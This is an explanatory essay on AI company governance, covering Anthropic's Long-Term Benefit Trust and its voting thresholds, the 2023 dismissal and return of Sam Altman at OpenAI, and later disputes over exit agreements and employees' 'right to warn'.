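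Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, and he could think of no reason to withhold it except that its terms were weak. One reader suggested that the terms might instead be strong enough to frighten investors who had just watched OpenAI's crisis. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence and some investors' dislike of it. An Anthropic employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, told him to expect more information about the company's governance. Stein-Perlman thought other groups might reasonably have some power over the Trust, but he wanted the public to know what that power was.

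He also worried about the failsafe, because neither Anthropic nor its lawyers had said how large a supermajority it required. He thought that if a few investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, held most of the shares, they might easily reach the threshold. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid provoking shareholders who could overrule them. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried later defended the clause. Fried also expected trustees to back down if investors strongly objected, but he thought this made the arrangement workable.

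Israel told TIME that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so they could not elect directors, and their shares would not count toward a supermajority. The same was true of Series B shares, many of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed. A person familiar with the matter said that Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic.

If Israel was right, the two companies could not abolish the Trust by vote. They still had practical power, because they had invested about $6 billion between them and Anthropic expected to need more money. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit research group, asked what the directors would do if the money ran out. They might have to choose between letting the company collapse and accepting a large technology company's terms, and their duties could lead them to accept. Amodei thought Anthropic could keep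 up with richer rivals by getting more out of fewer resources.

Stein-Perlman's third worry was that Anthropic and its shareholders could enforce the Trust, which sounded to him like a way to subvert it. This was probably his weakest point, since every purpose trust needs someone to enforce it. He later wrote that someone had told him the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he hadn't verified this. Outsiders could not rule out a broader power without the text of the agreement.

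The Trust also appeared to be late in electing a fifth director. Vox had reported that the election would happen in autumn 2023, but by late May 2024 Anthropic had not said whether it had. Two days after Stein-Perlman's post, the company announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps. In mid-June Stein-Perlman still did not know the reason for the delay.

Readers argued over whether "powerless" was fair. One said the word should apply only if investors could easily stop the Trust, for instance with a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another thought there was probably more than a 10% chance that the Trust was powerless. A third pointed to OpenAI's directors, who had the right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The defender of the Trust replied that their attempt might have succeeded under slightly different circumstances. On the public evidence,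 "powerless" was too strong, because the Trust could put people on the board and everyone agreed that an ordinary majority of shareholders could not undo it.

### What the certificate showed

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware, and he quoted its voting rules in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers in the certificate either by a single vote of all voting shares except Class T or by separate votes of three groups. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained its third seat.

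| Votes needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote of all voting shares except Class T | 75% | 85% |
| Or all three separate votes: | | |
| Founders' voting common shares | Majority | 75% |
| Series A shares, from the 2021 round | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares, held mostly by later investors | Majority | 75% |

In the single vote, holders of just over 25% of the votes could block a change before November 2025, and holders of just over 15% could do so afterwards. The Trust could not vote against a change itself, so it had to rely on sympathetic shareholders to block one. The separate votes gave the founders a veto, but also let the founders and investors change the Trust's powers with simple majorities until November 2025. Anthropic had mentioned only "sufficiently large supermajorities". Stein-Perlman called that description odd and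 misleading if it referred to the certificate, but acknowledged that it might refer to the Trust Agreement.

These rules gave the Trust some protection if only the founders or only the investors later wanted to abolish it, but much less if both did.

At least 75% of the directors also had to approve the change, which meant four on a full board of five. Once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have to vote to weaken it, and the Trust could remove them first. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the Trust's place in the certificate very well. But the protection depended on the Trust filling its seats. In mid-2024 the board had four members, and the Trust had appointed only one of them, Kreps. If the rule counted only sitting directors, the other three could have given the board's approval without him.

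Stein-Perlman found no serious flaw in the certificate, but he isn't a corporate lawyer and asked for an expert to check it. One clause seemed to bar Anthropic from weakening the Class T shares at all while the Trust held them. That seemed inconsistent with the amendment rules, and he suspected he had misread the clause. Another clause gave the Trust five days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred shares with at least half the voting power. He would have preferred a threshold of 2%, since a company can also shift control through a series of smaller sales.

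The 75% and 85% figures are well supported because they come from a legal document filed with the state. The November date is too, since TIME reported the same schedule for the Trust's seats after seeing the incorporation documents and interviewing Israel. It is less certain that the 85% rule took effect unchanged, because the certificates Stein-Perlman shared run only to 2024 and Anthropic could have amended them before November 2025.

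The figures also don't show who held the votes. Stein-Perlman tried to work this out but found too little public information, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes. He tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable, but he still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least to let an outsider read it and report any serious problems.

### Whom the Trust chose

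Kreps, the Trust's first appointee, was the co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data infrastructure company. In its announcement, Anthropic stressed his experience building large technology companies and the value of his expertise to its business customers. It also announced that Luke Muehlhauser, the director whom Tallinn had championed, was leaving the board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

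In May 2025, the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder and former chief executive of Netflix. Anthropic reported that Shah, the Trust's chair, cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity. Critics noted that the Bowdoin program was about work, relationships and education, and asked whether he had ever said anything about AI causing a catastrophe. One critic suspected that the Trust wanted someone who would reassure investors after what had happened at OpenAI.

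One reason to appoint people like Kreps and Hastings is that someone who has run a large company may be better than a researcher at questioning a chief executive. Anthropic also had safety researchers on staff who could advise the directors. But the Trust can't overrule the board on a particular model, so it depends on its appointees' judgment in the rare cases where safety is expensive. The announcements didn't indicate how either man would decide such a case.

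The Trust was also losing expertise in AI safety. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Stein-Perlman regarded them as the Trust's two AI safety experts. Their departures left Shah, Bahl and Robinson to choose both the new trustees and the next directors. In 2025 they added Richard Fontaine, who ran the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. In 2026 Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust still looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

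The vacancies may also help explain why the Trust was slow to use its powers. It was due to control a second seat from July 2024 and a third from November 2024, but it did not announce Hastings until May 2025. Anthropic had promised only that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The company met that deadline, announcing in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority.

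## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and is replaced

Anthropic designed its Trust so that independent directors could one day oppose the company's management. OpenAI's nonprofit board already had that power, and on Friday, November 17, 2023, it announced that it had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats.

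One of the fullest accounts is *The Optimist* (2025), by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* (Al-Sibai). Several of the people involved have also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who voted to dismiss Altman and changed sides three days later. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

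### Nine directors become six

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year and nobody replaced them. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had started a competing AI company. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, had close ties to Musk, who was founding xAI. Will Hurd, a former congressman, was running for president.

| Director | Start of 2023 | Vote to dismiss Altman | After the settlement |
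|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | On the board | Excluded | Off until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman, president and chair | On the board | Excluded | Off |
| Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd | On the board | Already gone | Off |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | On the board | For | Off |
| Helen Toner, Georgetown University | On the board | For | Off |
| Tasha McCauley, technology entrepreneur | On the board | For | Off |
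| Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora | On the board | For | On the board |
| Bret Taylor and Larry Summers | Off | Off | On the board |

Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, a blog post that sides with the directors who dismissed Altman, counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to him, including Altman himself. By that count, the four who dismissed him would have lost five to four if all nine had voted. They also couldn't have held a valid meeting on their own, because Delaware's default rules require five directors for a quorum on a board of nine. On a board of six, the four were both a quorum and a majority.

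In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but didn't think it feasible. He was waiting for a majority of the board to be "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The seats stayed empty because the directors were fighting over who should fill them. According to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey described a year-long power struggle over the board's membership. Unless a Delaware company's own documents set a different rule, filling a board vacancy takes a majority of the directors in office, which meant four out of six. Altman and Brockman needed two more votes, and the three directors from outside the company needed one. Each side had good reason to block the other's candidates, since one or two appointments could settle who controlled OpenAI.

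Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Altman blundered by not getting more allies onto the board, since he knew plenty of qualified people who would have supported him. His best chance was early in 2023, when his departing allies could still have voted for their own replacements.

### What the four directors knew

Toner and McCauley were safety advocates, and Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems. But none of the three has said that the board acted because of a dispute over a particular model's safety. Toner testified that the board acted because of a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman rejected this and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

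Some of the alleged deceptions were about safety procedures. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

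Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. McCauley learned of it when an employee stopped her as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*.

In a third allegation, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip review by the joint board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati, asked under oath whether she believed he was telling the truth, answered "no". According to Hagey, the company's top lawyer denied giving that advice. Zvi considers the decision to skip the review defensible and objects only to the alleged lie about it.

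Other complaints concerned money and ordinary reporting to the board. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million. He said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, and that he didn't benefit from it. But OpenAI had presented him as a director with no financial interest in the company, so the ownership mattered even if he made no money from it.

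The directors also had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter and testified that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but her account agrees with Toner's. The omission looks worse in hindsight, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and few people expected it to become so popular.

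The allegation Zvi finds most serious is that Altman lied to one director about another in order to get rid of a third. In October 2023 Toner published a research paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of it, but according to Hagey, McCauley had said no such thing. Objecting to the paper was not unreasonable in itself. Sutskever testified that he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner.

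Murati also complained about how Altman ran the company. She testified that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he set executives against each other. She told the directors that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she promised not to share her feedback with the board.

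The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and a second memo about Brockman. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. She had heard from another executive why Altman left his previous job, and Sutskever repeated her account without checking it with that executive. He didn't speak to the company's lawyer about GPT-4 Turbo and never found out whether the model had gone through the review. The memo named several people the board might want to interview, but he couldn't recall discussing that suggestion with the other directors. He told OpenAI's lawyer that the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but also said that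 nothing he had learned since had changed his view.

The outside directors had learned some things independently of Murati. Toner had checked the GPT-4 approvals, McCauley had heard about India from someone else, and the board knew it hadn't been told about ChatGPT before its release. The case for distrusting Altman therefore didn't depend on one unhappy executive, though several of the most vivid examples came from her.

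### Why they acted in secret and said so little

Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner has also said that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to fight them if he got any hint of their plans.

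Their fear was reasonable, because the board would have split three to three if Altman had won Sutskever back. They also believed that Altman had just tried to push one of them out.

But secrecy stopped them from preparing. They couldn't interview the witnesses in the memo without alerting Altman. They couldn't sound out Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, or find out how staff would react. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

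The directors' silence after the dismissal is harder to explain. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. According to Hagey, the directors felt they couldn't reveal that so much of their evidence came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. Toner has said that people inside OpenAI were afraid of retaliation. Naming a source could therefore have done real harm. This explains why the directors withheld the screenshots, but not why they told staff nothing about the GPT-4 approvals or the startup fund, which they could have described without mentioning Murati. It also doesn't explain why they failed to give their reasons to Murati herself, who knew what she had told them.

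Lawyers usually advise a board to say little about an executive it has dismissed, because each accusation gives that person something to sue over. The directors had lawyers while they were planning the dismissal, and legal caution may well explain the vague public statement. It explains less well why they said so little in private to senior executives who were deciding whether to resign. The directors may also have doubted that they could defend details they hadn't checked.

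### Five days

The board voted on Thursday, November 16, to dismiss Altman. Investors had no part in the decision. On Friday the directors told him in a video call that Brockman, the board's chair, did not attend. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, quotes a business law scholar who could hardly believe that a chair didn't know about the decision. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

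Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He has said he intended to accept the dismissal until others began to fight it. But he told The New Yorker that his phone records showed more than 12 hours of calls a day. The directors pressed him in one of those calls to admit a pattern of deception. He replied, "I can't change my personality," according to people on the call.

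The directors were already losing the argument inside the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By Saturday evening, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) had the phrase "boardroom coup" in its headline.

At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit if they did neither. The executives also argued that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that a collapse would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that a collapse would be consistent with the mission.

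Toner's reply was defensible as a statement of a charity director's duty, since a company could be so dangerous that closing it would serve the nonprofit's purpose. Sutskever agreed that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but did not think it was true in November 2023. The reply was a disastrous thing to say to frightened colleagues, and staff quoted it in their letter against the board.

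Over the weekend the company told employees that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. This ruled out the explanations that might have persuaded staff to accept the decision, and the company gave no details about the breakdown.

The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever testified that, on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea but remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied arranging the call and said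 Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support.

The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify. One may have been an old contract with Microsoft. According to Amodei's notes, as reported by The New Yorker, he discovered in 2019 that Microsoft's investment terms let it block any merger by OpenAI. He had wanted to preserve the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival, and told the magazine that the clause betrayed most of the Charter. If the clause was still in force, Microsoft could have stopped the directors from merging OpenAI with Anthropic even if everyone else had agreed.

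The call also made the directors look partisan, because Toner had just praised Anthropic in print and had once worked for Open Philanthropy, which had ties to the Amodeis through Karnofsky. OpenAI's lawyer went through each of these connections with Sutskever. They don't prove that anyone planned the dismissal to help Anthropic. Sutskever, who wrote the memo and wanted Altman gone, opposed the merger.

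On Sunday, November 19, the directors negotiated over Altman's return, but the talks failed. Murati had by then sided with Altman, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, and he reportedly planned to leave unless the directors could document their reasons.

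That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI staff published their letter. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, and that they might move there unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Hundreds had signed by that afternoon, and more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually did. Taylor later put the share at over 95%.

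### Why the staff letter worked

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to quit believable. An employee who quits alone gives up a job and perhaps valuable shares, and the company carries on. Microsoft offered to hire the whole staff to work under Altman, using Microsoft's computers. If the staff had accepted, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees.

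Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. An investor group led by Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Few buyers would have paid that price for a company whose staff were leaving, and a job at Microsoft would not have replaced the money from the sale.

It's hard to tell how many people signed for money and how many because they trusted Altman or were angry with the board. As the list grew, signing became safer and not signing became riskier, because Altman looked increasingly likely to return and could see whose names were missing. The letter is therefore better evidence of what staff were willing to do than of what they privately thought of him.

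Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and feared "the company completely blowing up". Field (2026) judged in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the documents Murati produced mostly confused her own story.

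He denied being worried about his shares that weekend. By the time of the trial they were worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him a reason to testify favorably about the company. That makes his testimony more credible where he stood by his criticisms of Altman, and perhaps less credible where he blamed the board's inexperience for the process.

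The directors agreed late on Tuesday, November 21, that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board would consist of D'Angelo; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat.

The departing directors got two concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and an outside law firm would investigate what had happened. The new directors had more business experience, but Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried they lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

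Nobody had the legal power to force the directors out, because OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders and neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote. The directors could have kept their seats and confirmed Shear as chief executive, but they resigned because the staff could still leave.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

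WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and partners as causes. The firm found that the board had acted in good faith and within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that the directors had not anticipated the instability that followed, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

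Some news reports, such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), were more favorable to Altman than the findings. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require dismissal, which leaves open whether it justified dismissal. Boards may replace a chief executive they no longer trust, and WilmerHale accepted that OpenAI's board had the right to do so.

The finding about safety is also narrower than it sounds. The directors complained that Altman had given them false information about safety reviews. They could hold that view without thinking that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, and WilmerHale's lawyers could truthfully classify it as a matter of trust. But safety and trust were hard to separate for a board that existed to supervise a potentially dangerous technology, because directors can't judge whether safety checks are adequate if they can't rely on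 what the chief executive tells them about those checks.

The main objection to the review is that OpenAI never published a report. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. The lawyers gave their findings to some directors orally. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received such a briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this claim "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told The New Yorker that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary.

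Critics also object that Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. They were running a company that depended on him and had strong reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever, who was by then at odds with Altman, testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Without a report, outsiders can't check whether the lawyers tested the specific allegations or only looked for conduct serious enough to require a dismissal.

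### Three explanations for the directors' defeat

One explanation is that the directors had a reasonable case but handled it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Executives asked for reasons and got almost none. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar, told MacLellan during the crisis that the board might have made the right decision but put its own mission at risk by carrying it out poorly. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors were well meaning but wrong, and that anyone who dismissed Altman owed staff a clear and convincing explanation.

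The best evidence for this view is that Murati and Sutskever both ended up supporting Altman's return after criticising him severely. If the directors had secured Murati's public backing before Friday, the staff would have heard from a respected executive who was prepared to run the company. A fuller statement might not have been enough without her, because Altman would have disputed each example and several were second-hand.

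Others think no preparation would have helped, because the structure gave the board legal control of a company that depended on other people's money and labour. Microsoft supplied the computing and most of the capital. Employees held shares whose value rose with commercial success. *Amoral Drift* argues that staff and suppliers can undo a social commitment even when shareholders can't, and these events fit that theory closely. The governance experts MacLellan interviewed disagreed about whether OpenAI's model could ever have worked. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University thought the nonprofit structure was sensible but the pressure to make money from the technology might have been too great.

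The speed of the collapse supports this explanation, as does the fact that the directors were never outvoted, but neither shows that failure was inevitable. Ordinary companies also depend on their staff and funders, and their boards sometimes dismiss popular founders. Microsoft wanted a working OpenAI and might have accepted a successor it had helped choose. The board also dismissed Altman at an unusually bad time, when a large share sale was about to close. The structure made failure likely, but a better-prepared board could have chosen another month and had a successor ready.

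Finally, the directors may simply have been wrong to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not mandate removal supports this, as does the poor checking of Sutskever's memo. No single incident was damning, and Altman had innocent explanations for some. Sutskever's change of sides is weaker evidence than it appears, because he said he was trying to save the company, and two years later he still stood by what he had written.

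David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it unreliable information or makes false statements about safety reviews. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume their version of the facts was true. His conclusion is still hard to dispute if those facts are right, and testimony from Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever supports many of them.

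The directors could have tried something less drastic, such as a reprimand or stricter rules about what Altman had to tell them. Toner has said they were already trying to improve the board's processes before that autumn. New rules would still have depended on Altman's reports, and McCauley testified that by then the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

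## 2024 and 2025: former staff turn to public warnings and to legislation

On May 26, 2024, six months after losing their seats on OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. Over the next 18 months, former OpenAI staff and safety groups made much the same case to the press, the US Congress and the California legislature.

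Toner and McCauley argued from their own experience. They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, and its control by a charity made it a favourable test of self-governance. Anderson (2024), in *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, quotes their view that self-governance fails "even with every advantage". The reason they gave was that it "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024) reports that they also cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff.

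Toner (2024) gave more of the reasoning to a US Senate subcommittee that September, in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*. She said that many people at the leading companies expect to build AI as capable as a human within 10 or 20 years, and some within three. Many of them also think it could be extremely dangerous. But there is no agreed way to measure the danger and no clear standard for when a model is safe enough, while competition for money and staff gives the companies strong reasons to hurry. As a result, the launch date determines how much safety work gets done in some companies.

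The board's collapse within five days is good evidence that self-governance is unreliable, which is all Toner and McCauley needed to show. One company is still weak evidence for a claim about all AI companies, and "every advantage" is too generous given the directors' own mistakes. Their successors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in The Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". That answers a complaint about one chief executive, but it has little bearing on whether commercial pressure would defeat the next board.

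The harder problem for Toner and McCauley, which they acknowledged, is that a company able to defeat its own board can also lobby a legislature. They warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies or shield the largest ones from competition, and they urged policymakers to write the rules independently of the leading AI companies.

### The exit agreements

Earlier that May, Kelsey Piper of Vox had reported why former OpenAI staff so rarely discussed the company in public. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In a passage that Willison quotes, Piper wrote that this equity was probably worth millions of dollars to a typical departing employee.

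Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, had refused to sign the agreement, though he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His comments online were among the first public indications that such agreements existed.

Altman said on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Documents that Vox published a few days later made his claim not to have known harder to believe. In April 2023 he had signed incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). The papers gave OpenAI almost unlimited authority to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it. Altman may have signed the papers without reading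 them closely, but Todor Markov, a former employee who had moved to Anthropic, later told a court that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI also put pressure on people who hesitated. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. According to the excerpts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, one man who got legal advice then received a different warning, that he might be unable to sell his equity. Employees of a private company can't sell shares on a stock exchange, so their equity may be worth very little to them if the company shuts them out of the sales it arranges.

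Within about a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees in a memo of May 23 that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It apologised and dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also released former staff from their existing non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore said the release covered most past employees.

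The timing helped the critics, because Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a safety team together, had just announced that they were leaving OpenAI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI depended on recruiting scarce researchers, so it couldn't easily defend a contract that threatened their pay, and it had almost nothing to lose by removing it.

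Anthropic had routinely put milder non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. It said it had never tied the terms to vested equity, but at least some of the agreements barred the signer from mentioning the terms. Anthropic began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

OpenAI's critics could also challenge the agreements under existing law. US securities rules forbid companies to discourage people from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and a letter of July 1, 2024 urged its chair to act on it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley (2024)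 asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

The complaint could have only a limited effect on safety, because the SEC enforces securities law and a company can release a dangerous model without violating that law.

### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, and the other two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of them still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

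The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments about them and none to tell the public. They said that until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower laws, which cover reports of crimes, don't protect people who report risks that are not yet regulated. The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives.

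They asked companies to accept four principles. The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published meet some of them.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement that bars criticism over risks, and no threat to vested equity | Dropped the terms in May 2024 and released most former staff | Promises that no clause will block safety concerns or hide its own existence |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Runs an anonymous line through its compliance team, which may refer a concern to the board's safety committee | Takes anonymous reports through executives, or a director if the report concerns the officer in charge, and updates the board quarterly |
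| Freedom to raise concerns with the public as well as the board and regulators, while protecting trade secrets | Lets staff go to public authorities without notice, but lists media leaks as misconduct | Promises not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Makes no general promise | Makes no such promise |

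The details come from OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and the governance section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Not all of these changes were responses to the letter. OpenAI had agreed to drop the exit terms 12 days before the letter appeared, and it had set up its anonymous line in April 2024, according to an OpenAI page about the policy.

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published one in December 2025 that covered only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. By January 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI whistleblowers. AIWI judged OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive in the industry, but warned that promises in such policies may not be enforceable, because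 American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

The companies have a reasonable objection to the demand about confidential information, because an employee who loses an internal argument could decide that the process had failed and publish secrets that help a competitor or a criminal. The signatories tried to limit this risk by agreeing that employees should first use an anonymous internal process, once an adequate one exists, but they didn't say who would judge whether it was adequate. One answer comes from European law, which, according to a summary in an appendix to OpenAI's policy, may protect someone who goes public if the authorities failed to act in time or if the danger is imminent.

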